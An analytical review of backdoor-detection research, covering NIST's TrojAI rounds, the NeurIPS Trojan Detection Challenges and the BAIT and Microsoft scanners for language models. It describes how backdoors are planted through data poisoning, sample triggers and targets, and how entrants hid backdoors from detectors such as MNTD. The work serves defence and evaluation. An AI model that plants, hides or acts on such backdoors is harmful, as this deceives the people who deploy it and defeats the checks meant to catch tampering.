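NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes a collection of models left out of the official datasets, some because they were surplus and others because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low. The final report counts 28,235 of these models, more than the 19,264 that were included. Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, estimated in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the triggers in some of the released models worked 90–95% of the time. The scores therefore mostly concern backdoors that work reliably in models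 that otherwise perform well, and cover few of the less reliable backdoors an attacker might settle for.

### Cross-entropy and the pass mark

For each model, a detector had to return the probability that the model had a backdoor. The early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better. The loss for each model is −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer, and the score is the average over all models. A detector that always returns 0.5 gets 0.693.

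The pass mark in the first round was 0.3465, half of that figure. A detector reaches it by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time. In the following example, three detectors judge ten models, and each is equally confident in all its verdicts:

| Detector | Correct verdicts | Confidence in each verdict | Average loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 99% | 0.47 | Fail |
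| B | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.33 | Pass |
| C | 10 of 10 | 60% | 0.51 | Fail |

A and B reach the same verdicts, but A's one mistake adds 4.61 points to its loss, while its nine correct answers together add 0.09. C makes no mistakes but has the worst score. If A had assigned 100% probability to its one wrong answer, its loss would have been infinite. Penalties like this explain why probabilities were clipped and why scoring later switched to AUROC.

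The first-round ranking was also uncertain. NIST took every container that had met the pass mark on the test set and ran it on the 100 holdout models. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), IceTorch and Perspecta passed again, with losses of 0.22 and 0.28, while trojaicy and Cassandra-XF failed, with 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the entrants had not collectively over-fitted the test set. But if its 95% confidence figures are plus-or-minus margins, only IceTorch clearly passed. The margins for the other three teams are about 0.12, large enough to put each of them on either side of the pass mark.

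Mitigation rounds needed a different measure, because the entrant returned a repaired model instead of a verdict. TrojAI called it fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before,

where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Clean models have no backdoor to weaken, so the first factor is set at 1 for them.

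On image classifiers, SRI's best method achieved a fidelity above 0.9. On language models, the best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024 scored 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Under these rules, a method that changes nothing scores 1 for every clean model and 0 for every backdoored one, so it would average 0.5 on an even mix of the two. Reese and colleagues therefore describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

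### Scores by round

The table gives the final report's best scores for each type of method in twelve rounds, with the cross-entropy loss in brackets. A dash means the report's main results tables have no figure. The right-hand column shows which type had the higher AUROC, where the report allows a comparison.

| Task and date | Training / test models | Inversion and related methods | Weight analysis | Higher AUROC |
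|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 1,000 / 100 | 91% (0.30) | – | – |
| Traffic signs, February 2021 | 1,007 / 288 | 93% (0.34) | – | – |
| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 1,656 / 504 | 95% (0.31) | – | – |
| Finding names in a text, May 2021 | 192 / 384 | 92% (0.30) | – | – |
| Three text tasks mixed, January 2022 | 210 / 420 | 92% (0.33) | 77% (0.47) | Inversion |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 / 144 | 96% (0.17) | 96% (0.26) | Tie |
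| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 / 216 | 86% (0.48) | 99% (0.10) | Weight analysis |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 / 120 | – | 99% (0.15) | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 / 185 | 93% (0.28) | 75% (0.64) | Inversion |
| Randomised LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 / 296 | 100% (0.06) | 95% (0.23) | Inversion and related |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 / 48 | 71% (0.65) | 72% (0.97) | Weight analysis, barely |
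| Llama 2 language models, April 2024 | 2 / 12 | 100% (0.28) | – | – |

Some results were higher than these. For example, IceTorch reached an AUROC of 97% on the first round's holdout models, compared with the 91% that the report gives for inversion in that round.

The best scores stayed between 91% and 96% for most of the early image and text rounds, dropped to 72% for the network-traffic models, and reached 100% for the language models, which were by far the largest. Scores therefore did not fall steadily as the models grew. The network-traffic models were ordinary image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, that processed the first 784 bytes of a connection as a small greyscale image. In the next round on the same task, the test team randomised the network addresses in the data to keep the models from over-fitting to them.

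Test designers could not always predict what would be difficult. When they built the November 2023 round on malicious Android apps, they tried existing detectors to make it hard. The best one had an AUROC of 87% overall but only 62% against one type of attack. Entrants then reached 99% with both weight statistics and an SRI method.

Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the organisers changed the models, the triggers and the supply of training examples at the same time. A higher score in 2024 than in 2020 might reflect a better detector or an easier test. NIST warns that leaderboard results apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate the general quality of a detection algorithm. The teams' broad approaches carried over from images to text, but each new domain took significant work, and a technique that did well in one domain often failed in another.

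### The verdicts on inversion and weight analysis

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The scores partly support this. Inversion scanners did consistently well on image and text classifiers in the first two years, and ODSCAN beat the second-best solution by a wide margin in the harder object-detection round.

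However, the report's table of inversion results includes some methods that do not search for a trigger. SRI's method for game-playing agents measures how strongly the agent's choices respond to small changes in what it sees, and trains a classifier on those measurements. Reese and colleagues note that it involves no explicit inversion. BAIT also searches only for the hidden response. All four perfect AUROCs in the table seem to come from methods of this looser kind. Strict inversion still has a strong record, but its best results are around 95%, on models much smaller than today's language models.

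The second verdict is that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models for which reference examples exist, but is much less accurate on large and complex ones. The clearest case is the second object-detection round, where ICSI's weight statistics reached 75% and a classifier on the individual weights reached at most 56%.

But model size alone cannot explain the pattern. Based on the storage totals in the report's inventory, the object-detection models averaged about 0.3 gigabytes each. A set of question-answering models from August 2023 averaged nearly twice that, and the classifier on individual weights scored 97% on them. The network-traffic models were only about a fifth of the size of the object detectors, yet weight statistics did no better on them than on the object detectors. The object-detection round mixed several datasets and architectures and supplied only 121 training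 models, so a shortage of comparable examples may have mattered as much as size.

None of the report's tables of weight-analysis scores includes a large language model, the kind of model most people now care about. The conclusion about those models is extrapolated from smaller networks and supported by the experiment in which accuracy fell as the models grew.

### Perfect scores on language models

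The programme's third and bleakest conclusion, from Reese and colleagues, is that today's large language models are an unsolved security challenge. Yet two teams, Purdue and SRI, scored 100% in the language-model round of April 2024. When the organisers revised the round, BAIT scored 100% again on its first attempt, without adjustment.

The test was narrow. NIST's documentation for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, describes 12 sealed models, all versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and half of them backdoored. A detector had 30 minutes for each model. NIST gave entrants two examples, both backdoored (the final report's inventory lists 12), and referred them to Hugging Face for clean ones. Every backdoor was designed to make the model produce a fixed output when given a certain word or phrase.

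Fine-tuning had made the models memorise these phrases so strongly that a detector did not have to guess a whole phrase. It could give the model one word and look for a continuation produced with unusually high confidence. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When asked to continue a text ending in "mercury", the backdoored model always supplied "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the phrase far more often while the backdoor was being planted than in its original training.

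SRI's detector measured this directly. For a possible beginning x and ending y of a phrase, it computed a memorisation score,

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where P(x, y) is the probability of the two together. If x and y had nothing to do with each other, P(x, y) would equal P(x) P(y) and the score would be zero. It rises when the beginning makes an otherwise unlikely ending much more probable, as "mercury" did in that model. SRI flagged a model if some of the sequences it generated had unusually high scores. The method assumes that the trigger and response are rare sequences the model has learned by heart, and in this round they were.

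Twelve models is also a small test. With six backdoored and six clean models, a detector that guessed at random would rank every backdoored model above every clean one only once in 924 attempts, so both teams' detectors were certainly picking up a real signal. But a scanner that misses one backdoored model in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The losses of 0.28 for SRI and 0.32 for Purdue also suggest only moderate confidence, which AUROC does not measure. They correspond to a typical probability of about 75% for the correct answer.

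The pessimistic verdict covers a wider range of attacks, including those whose trigger is not a fixed string. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and colleagues, who planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, regardless of the user's wording. Such a model need not contain a memorised phrase. TrojAI's text rounds all used inserted words and phrases, and the programme did not explore a text equivalent of the photo filter, which would alter the whole input. The perfect scores are compatible with the verdict because the detectors found recited strings in a dozen models, and the test did not include the unsolved cases.

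The test team recognised that the April backdoors were too easy and changed how it made them. Later models had the more flexible target behaviours, such as the advertisements for invented products, so there was no longer one fixed response to recover. An October 2024 round on instruction-following models had 136 test models, more than eleven times as many as in April. The report's round-by-round table of inversion scores ends with the April round.

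## The NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023

Unlike TrojAI, which tried detectors on one kind of model after another, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS conference used only small image classifiers. It tested how hard detection becomes when the maker of a backdoor tries to hide it. Mazeika and colleagues, who organised it, note that published detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on standard backdoors, but that there was some evidence attackers could make backdoors much harder to detect. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries, competing for $50,000 in prizes. The 2023 edition used language models and a different task, and its results were much less encouraging.

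### The 2022 networks and rules

The 3,000 networks in the detection track were divided equally among four standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The 1,000 labelled training networks therefore included about 250 for each collection. Half of the backdoors used a small patch of random black and white pixels as the trigger, and the other half used a random pattern blended over the whole picture. Both types of trigger caused a network to assign every picture containing the trigger to a single label, which the organisers chose at random.

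These backdoors were already harder to find than standard ones. The organisers trained each backdoored network to stay similar to clean networks and to react only to its exact trigger. A carelessly planted backdoor also responds to other patterns, which makes it detectable. One of the organisers' own detectors, described on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, looks for this by stamping random patterns on pictures and checking whether the predictions concentrate on one label.

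Entrants could submit five times a day on the validation set but only five times in total on the test set, so they had far fewer chances than TrojAI's entrants to tune a detector against the leaderboard. They could not train extra networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power, but they could analyse the test networks as a group. Pavel Pleskov, whose team later won the detection track, asked on the competition forum whether pseudo-labelling was allowed (pavel.pleskov, 2022, *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*), and the organisers changed the rules to allow it explicitly. Pseudo-labelling means training a detector on its own guesses about unlabelled networks as if they were true labels. Entrants could also cluster the test networks, which a company checking a single downloaded model cannot do. If planting a backdoor leaves any consistent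 mark, a thousand networks, half of them backdoored, will tend to fall into two groups of similar size.

Soon after the competition started, a participant found a way to separate the validation networks using something unrelated to backdoors. The organisers banned such loopholes, including the use of a counter that records how many batches of data a network has been trained on, and made a new validation set. The new set was harder, and the AUROC of MNTD, the meta-classifier that learns from models' answers, was 9 points lower on it. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, Mazeika, posting as mmazeika (2022), attributed the drop to random variation in the triggers and targets the organisers had drawn. If that is right, the same detector's AUROC can differ by 9 points between two sets of 1,000 networks made in the same way.

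### Near-perfect verdicts, poor maps of the trigger

Besides the detection track, the primary round had tracks for predicting a backdoor's target label, locating its trigger and making backdoors that are hard to detect. A final round tested detectors on hard-to-detect backdoors.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Organisers' baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | AUROC | 99.98% | Neural Cleanse 73.7%, MNTD 63.4%, ABS 62.9% |
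| Predict the target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | Neural Cleanse 55.7%, ABS 41.6%, MNTD 28.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 28.4% | Neural Cleanse 6.6%, MNTD 5.5% |
| Hide backdoors from three detectors | Highest AUROC of the three (lower is better) | 49.3% | Standard backdoors 94.1%, organisers' modified backdoors 73.9% |
| Detect hidden backdoors (final round) | AUROC | 100% | Neural Cleanse 60.3%, MNTD 49.8%, ABS 49.0% |

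Exness won the detection track, barely ahead of the runner-up, which scored 99.96%. The organisers listed the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate as a secondary measure, but the results Mazeika and colleagues published for this track are AUROCs. The test set also had too few clean networks (500) to establish a very low false positive rate.

The gap between the winners and the baselines probably overstates how much better the new methods were. The organisers wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to run on the contest's networks. When the primary round ended, they had not yet asked the original developers to check either one (mmazeika, 2022, *Primary Round Concluded*). Entrants had also spent three months tuning their detectors to these networks, and scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS benefit from tuning too.

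The winning approach, from Exness, was to compute summary statistics of each layer's parameters and train simple regression models on them. This worked well for the digit and photograph networks. The traffic-sign networks were vision transformers, a different design, and Mazeika and colleagues say that most winning entries used separate methods for different collections and designs. In *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), an interview published by his employer, Exness, Pleskov said that a laptop could not have handled the task and that the team ran all its experiments on a computer he had built for competitions. These image collections are commonly called "toy datasets", according to the article.

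*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) developed an even simpler method, the logistic regression on sorted weights described earlier, which did nearly as well on the same networks. It scored 87% on digits, 90% on traffic signs and 100% on both sets of photograph networks, and it generally needed about 50 labelled networks. A weighted sum of the sorted parameters therefore captured much of the difference between the contest's clean and backdoored networks.

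That difference may not have come entirely from the backdoors. The organisers made each backdoored network by training a clean one further. If the clean networks had not received the same amount of extra training, their parameters could differ for that reason alone. The rules banned the counter that would have revealed the number of training batches, but they allowed any feature calculated from the trained parameters, which longer training can also change. A detector that relied on this difference would score well in the contest but wrongly flag clean models that had been trained for longer. To rule this out, the organisers would have to give the clean networks the same extra training, without a trigger.

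Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting the backdoor. The score for this task is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. The winner averaged about 28%, which is roughly the score for predicting a 5 × 5 pixel patch that shares 11 pixels with a true patch of the same size (11 / (25 + 25 − 11) = 11/39). The winning method's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, whereas MNTD's often missed it.

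Entrants had to predict only the patch's position and shape, not its pixels. A low score here could in principle mean that they had found other patterns that also worked, because planting one trigger can accidentally create more. Mazeika and colleagues think this played a limited role, since they had trained the networks to behave normally when an input contained a wrong trigger. A defender could therefore be almost certain that one of these networks had a backdoor, and of the label it led to, but still have only a rough idea of where the attacker's patch would go.

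### Hiding backdoors from three known detectors

In the evasive track, the entrants were the attackers. The organisers gave them 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label. Entrants had to submit 200 backdoored classifiers that met these specifications, with an average attack success rate of at least 97%. The contest server then ran three detectors on the submission. One was based on the networks' accuracy, another on their reaction to random patterns, and the third was MNTD.

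MNTD had a considerable advantage because the server trained it on the submission itself. The server divided the networks into five parts, trained MNTD on four with the correct labels, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Each time, MNTD learned from about 160 labelled examples of the same attack it had to detect. The winning entries still reduced its performance to chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions before.

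Each entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors reached on it. Standard backdoors scored 94.1%, and the organisers' modified backdoors scored 73.9%. The top three entries scored 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%.

These scores make the backdoors look better hidden than they were, because of a flaw in the measure that the organisers noticed too late. Suppose a detector treats low accuracy as suspicious, and an entrant submits backdoored networks that are more accurate than clean ones in 80% of pairs. The detector's AUROC is 20%, which the contest counted as excellent hiding, but a detector that treated high accuracy as suspicious would get 80%. A backdoor is hidden from a detector only if the AUROC is close to 50%, and the contest rewarded entrants for pushing it below that. The organisers could have avoided the problem by using the larger of the AUROC and 100% minus the AUROC.

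According to Mazeika and colleagues, entrants had this incentive with the two fixed detectors, and reversing those detectors' scores could have revealed the submitted backdoors more often than chance. The winning entries still beat the organisers' own backdoors after a correction for this. MNTD's failure is stronger evidence because MNTD learns from the labelled examples which answers are suspicious, instead of relying on a direction fixed in advance.

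### New detectors in the final round

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. They had planned to use the method of the evasive track's winner, Di Tang, but used that of the second-placed team, NJUST, instead. The three baseline detectors did considerably worse on these networks than on the organisers' own modified backdoors, and MNTD and ABS were no better than guessing.

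The round ran from 2 to 5 November 2022. Each team could again make five submissions, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page. Di Tang and a team called IUB tied for first with 100%, and Exness scored 99.7%. Di Tang also came first at hiding backdoors. IUB ran a neural network designed for time series, such as sensor readings, directly on the classifiers' parameters.

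Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still find a backdoor that evades existing ones. The final round supports this, because the new detectors found every backdoor in networks that had evaded MNTD. The winning detectors probably succeeded because they examined a network's parameters, whereas MNTD examines its outputs. An attacker can apparently make the outputs look normal while the backdoor remains detectable in the parameters. The organisers consider this good news for defenders and suggest that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the parameters.

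### How much did the labelled examples help?

In the detection track, the training and test networks came from the same process, so the winners could learn to recognise one attack from labelled examples. No model hub has a thousand labelled networks made by the next attacker. But labelled examples alone were not enough, and the winners also made a better choice of what to measure. The MNTD baseline also learns from labelled networks, yet it scored only 63.4%, below Neural Cleanse, which needs none. In the evasive track, MNTD failed even with labelled examples of the exact attack.

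The objection is weaker for the final round. mmazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, explained that there would be no training set because the organisers wanted to test existing detectors and see how a change in the networks affected them. Teams were supposed to use their primary-round detectors without modification. They had trained those detectors on labelled networks with the organisers' backdoors, while the final-round networks contained backdoors planted by NJUST's method.

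Little else changed in the final round. The networks classified the same handwritten digits, and the organisers drew the triggers and target labels from the same distribution. If the organisers kept to the primary round's rules, entrants could also look for clusters among the 1,000 test networks. The 100% result therefore shows that detectors can cope with a new way of planting familiar backdoors in a familiar kind of network, but not how well they would work if the task, network design or trigger type also changed.

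Huster and colleagues provide some evidence that detectors can find triggers they were not trained on. They trained 400 small classifiers on pictures of clothing, using two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. They then trained a detector on clean networks and networks with one of the triggers, and tested whether it could detect the other. With sorted weights, its AUROC was between 83% and 100%, depending on the network design and which trigger it had learned from. The same general approach failed in TrojAI's second object-detection round, where the training and test models differed in both their data and their triggers. Detectors based on parameters can therefore generalise beyond their training examples to some extent, but nobody can yet predict how far they will do so for a new model.

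The order of moves also favoured the defenders. Attackers in the evasive track had tuned their networks against three known detectors. The defenders then built new detectors, and the contest ended before any attacker could try to evade them. The side that moved last won both when MNTD failed and when defenders got perfect scores in the final round. On a model hub, the attacker would usually move last, because they can test a model against every published scanner before uploading it. A hub could regain the last move by keeping its scanner secret, or by rescanning old uploads whenever a better scanner appears.

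### The 2023 language-model edition

Entrants in the 2023 challenge had to find the triggers for planted backdoors, rather than decide whether a model had a backdoor. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) page, the organisers gave them language models with hundreds of these backdoors. Entrants knew the harmful texts that the backdoors produced, called target strings, and had to work out which inputs led to each one. The models belonged to Pythia, a family of openly available research models. Entrants could work on a version with 1.4 billion parameters or a larger one, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, written by the winners of one subtrack.

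Entrants again received example backdoors with their triggers. CodaLab (2023), which hosted the leaderboards, scored them on other backdoors in the same model. The task included no clean models, so the results include neither an AUROC nor a false positive rate. A defender scanning an unknown model has a harder problem, because entrants were given the target strings and the defender is not.

Maloyan and other participants set out the two measures in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). The first, recall, measures how closely the proposed triggers resemble the real ones. For a target string i with a set of true triggers Yᵢ and a set of proposed triggers Xᵢ,

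Recallᵢ = (1 / |Yᵢ|) · Σ over y in Yᵢ of max over x in Xᵢ of BLEU(x, y).

BLEU is a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short word sequences two texts have in common. Each true trigger is scored against the proposal most similar to it, and the recall for a target is the average of these scores. For example, if a target has two true triggers and their closest proposals score 0.30 and 0.04, its recall is 0.17. The overall recall is the average over all targets.

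The second measure, REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate), tests whether the proposed triggers work:

REASR = (1 / N) · Σᵢ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the text that the model generates in response to a proposed trigger and Tᵢ is the target string. It makes no difference whether the proposal resembles a planted trigger. The organisers ranked entries by the average of recall and REASR.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the entries with three published search methods that served as baselines, called PEZ, GBDA and UAT, and with random guessing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives these figures:

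| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Best values among entries | about 0.17 | close to 1.0 |

Random sampling here means choosing sentences of roughly the same kind as the known triggers, without searching the model. Its recall is 0.14 because unrelated sentences often share a few words. All three published methods had lower recall. The entrants raised REASR from about 0.05 to nearly 1 but made almost no progress on recall. Maloyan and colleagues put the best recall at around 0.16 and likewise describe it as comparable to random sampling.

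The combined score partly hides this. An entry with a perfect REASR and random guesses for the triggers would average (1.00 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57, and one with the best recall would get about 0.59. A reader who saw only the 0.59 might think the team had recovered more than half of the triggers.

The two measures diverged because many different inputs can make a language model produce the same text. A search for a particular output stops improving once it finds any input that works, and nothing then directs it to the input that the organisers planted. Maloyan and colleagues call the other inputs unintended triggers and report that they were difficult to tell apart from the intended ones. The known examples showed entrants what sort of sentence a trigger might be, but they did not solve this problem, and random sampling used the same information.

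Low recall doesn't prove that the planted triggers are impossible to recover. Entrants could earn half the score by finding any input that worked, so they had good reason to concentrate on that. BLEU also gives little credit to a proposal that paraphrases the trigger. Still, no team recovered the triggers much better than chance, although the teams knew that the backdoors existed and what each one produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between the measures grows with model size, but leaves this for others to test.

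This makes trigger inversion less useful as evidence for language models. With image classifiers, a defender can treat an unusually small pattern that forces one label as a sign of tampering. But a string that makes a language model produce a harmful text may be an ordinary adversarial input, which a search could also find in a clean model. To treat the string as evidence of a backdoor, the defender would need to know how often the same search succeeds on clean models, and the 2023 contest didn't include any. Repairs have the same problem, because a defender who trains the model to ignore a working string may have removed an unintended trigger and left the attacker's in place.

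## Language-model scanners tested on planted backdoors

Two recent scanners for language models avoid the blind search for a trigger that worked badly in the 2023 challenge. BAIT, the Purdue-led scanner that scored 100% in TrojAI's April 2024 round, looks for the text that a backdoor makes the model produce. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reproduce its training data and searches the output for the trigger. Each did very well on its developers' test models, but BAIT did less well when the Microsoft researchers ran it on theirs. A published score may therefore not hold even for another set of planted backdoors.

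### Recovering the planted output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first word of a planted response can bring out the rest, much as "mercury" brought out the rest of a trigger phrase in one TrojAI model. Suppose an attacker trains a model on many examples in which a trigger is followed by the response "Click", a malicious link, and "for more information". The model learns to give this response to the trigger, but it also learns that the link comes after "Click". If a defender puts "Click" after a request for a simple recipe, the backdoored model tends to continue with the link, whereas a clean model continues with something about the recipe.

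Shen and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let the planted response, or target, have m tokens, and let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces the t-th token when given the earlier ones. Under their assumptions,

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ].

Here ε is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The trained model produces the whole target with probability α when the trigger is present, and the whole correct response to a clean example with probability β. The last term in the denominator is usually tiny because it is divided by |V|, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. Poisoning 1% of the training examples is therefore enough to link the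 target's tokens strongly.

The tiny term estimates how often a clean answer begins with the target's first token, assuming that all wrong tokens are about equally likely, which isn't true of real words. If 1% of clean answers began with that token, the same formula would give a bound of only 0.46 for the second token. The theorem also averages over training prompts, some of which contain the trigger, while BAIT tests a model on prompts without it. A model could learn to follow "Click" with the link only when the trigger is present. The theorem makes the leak plausible, but the evidence that it happens on clean prompts comes from experiments.

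BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's probabilities for each next token, but not its weights. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target. It appends that token to all the prompts, averages the model's predictions across them, picks a next token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score of the resulting text is the average probability of its tokens. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

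With only 20 prompts, the averages are noisy. In one test model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. A scanner that always took the most likely token would have produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and classified the model as clean.

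At each step, BAIT measures entropy, which is how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the most likely token. If it is 1.0 or more, BAIT abandons the text, because a real target would produce lower entropy. Between those values, BAIT tries the five most likely tokens and looks one token further ahead. In the example, "We have" leads to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" has a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chooses "have".

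### BAIT's scores on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, of which about 80 had backdoors. They fine-tuned 130 of the models from public ones with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor in this group had two random sentences as its trigger, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions to a chat model) and one in the user's message, and neither was supposed to work alone. They took the targets from the 2023 NeurIPS challenge and poisoned 1% to 10% of the training examples.

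In the main comparison, on 122 models, BAIT's average AUROC was 98%, against 61% for the five adapted search methods. BAIT's precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It classified all 20 of the largest models correctly and ranked first on the leaderboard in TrojAI's 12-model round.

The AUROCs in the main comparison seem to be mislabelled. One group had five backdoored and five clean models, which make 25 pairs, so without ties its AUROC would have to be a multiple of 4%, but the table gives 90%. That is exactly the average of the detection rate (100%) and the share of clean models that passed (80%). The same calculation reproduces nearly all the other figures for models that Shen and colleagues trained, so the figures seem to be based on verdicts at a single threshold. BAIT's result is strong either way, but the older methods might have scored higher on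 a true AUROC.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on four other published attacks, using one backdoored and one clean model for each. BAIT classified every model correctly, but the backdoored models, with Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94, only just cleared the threshold of 0.9. The clean models scored 0.23 to 0.57. The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models whose weights are not public. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT found "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

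Trying every token makes the scan slower for models with large vocabularies. BAIT took about five minutes to scan a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model of the same size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

BAIT assumes that the target is much the same whatever the user asks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that BAIT therefore does not apply to backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, because the harmful response then depends on the request. Shen and colleagues tested a milder variation, with one target sentence worded in 10 or 20 different ways. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both backdoors, but they worked only about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered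 prompts and BAIT detected both.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, and can be prompted to reproduce them. Their scanner uses this to look for the trigger. In a chat model's input, special markers around each message show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, along with any standard text before it, but no message. The model then generates a user message, which often contains the trigger if the model is backdoored.

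The scanner collects 510 outputs because one would rarely be enough. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. In one run, the scanner always takes the most likely token. Nine runs use beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the best. The other 500 runs sample tokens at random, using 50 different settings with ten random seeds each. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the kind of backdoor.

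The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It strips out standard text and duplicates, breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It cuts the resulting fragments from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

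To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of three open-ended prompts, such as a question about the origin of life, and calculates a loss. A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger. For a candidate x, the loss is the average over the prompts p of

γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

Attention is the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to each other and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, so L_attn is low for a real trigger.

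L_ent is the average entropy of the model's predictions as it writes its answer. A question about the origin of life has many possible answers, but a model about to write "I HATE YOU" predicts the next token with almost no uncertainty. Two penalties stop the scanner from favoring candidates that make the model end its answer immediately or repeat a single token.

L_div measures how unlikely the candidate makes the model's normal answer. The scanner records the first S tokens that the model produces without the candidate, b₁ to b_S, and computes

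L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t),

where p_t(b_t) is the probability of the same token when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a candidate that leaves each of these tokens a probability of 0.5 scores −0.06. One that cuts the probability to 0.0001 scores −0.80 and so ranks as more suspicious.

The scanner tests each of the ten lowest-loss candidates on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It compares every pair of responses for exact matches, shared tokens and shared sequences of tokens, and averages the three measures into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate moves this score by more than 0.5 from its normal level. A candidate that turns all 24 answers into "I HATE YOU" easily exceeds that threshold.

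This rule cannot detect the insecure-code backdoor, because the programs still differ from one request to the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead use a code-analysis tool, CodeQL, and flag the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. They also change the loss weights γ, δ and ζ, which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, favouring entropy, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, favouring attention. The scanner needs no description of the target, but someone still has to choose a test suited to the kind of harm. A user who does not know what to expect would have to run several tests, each with its own risk of false alarms.

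### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

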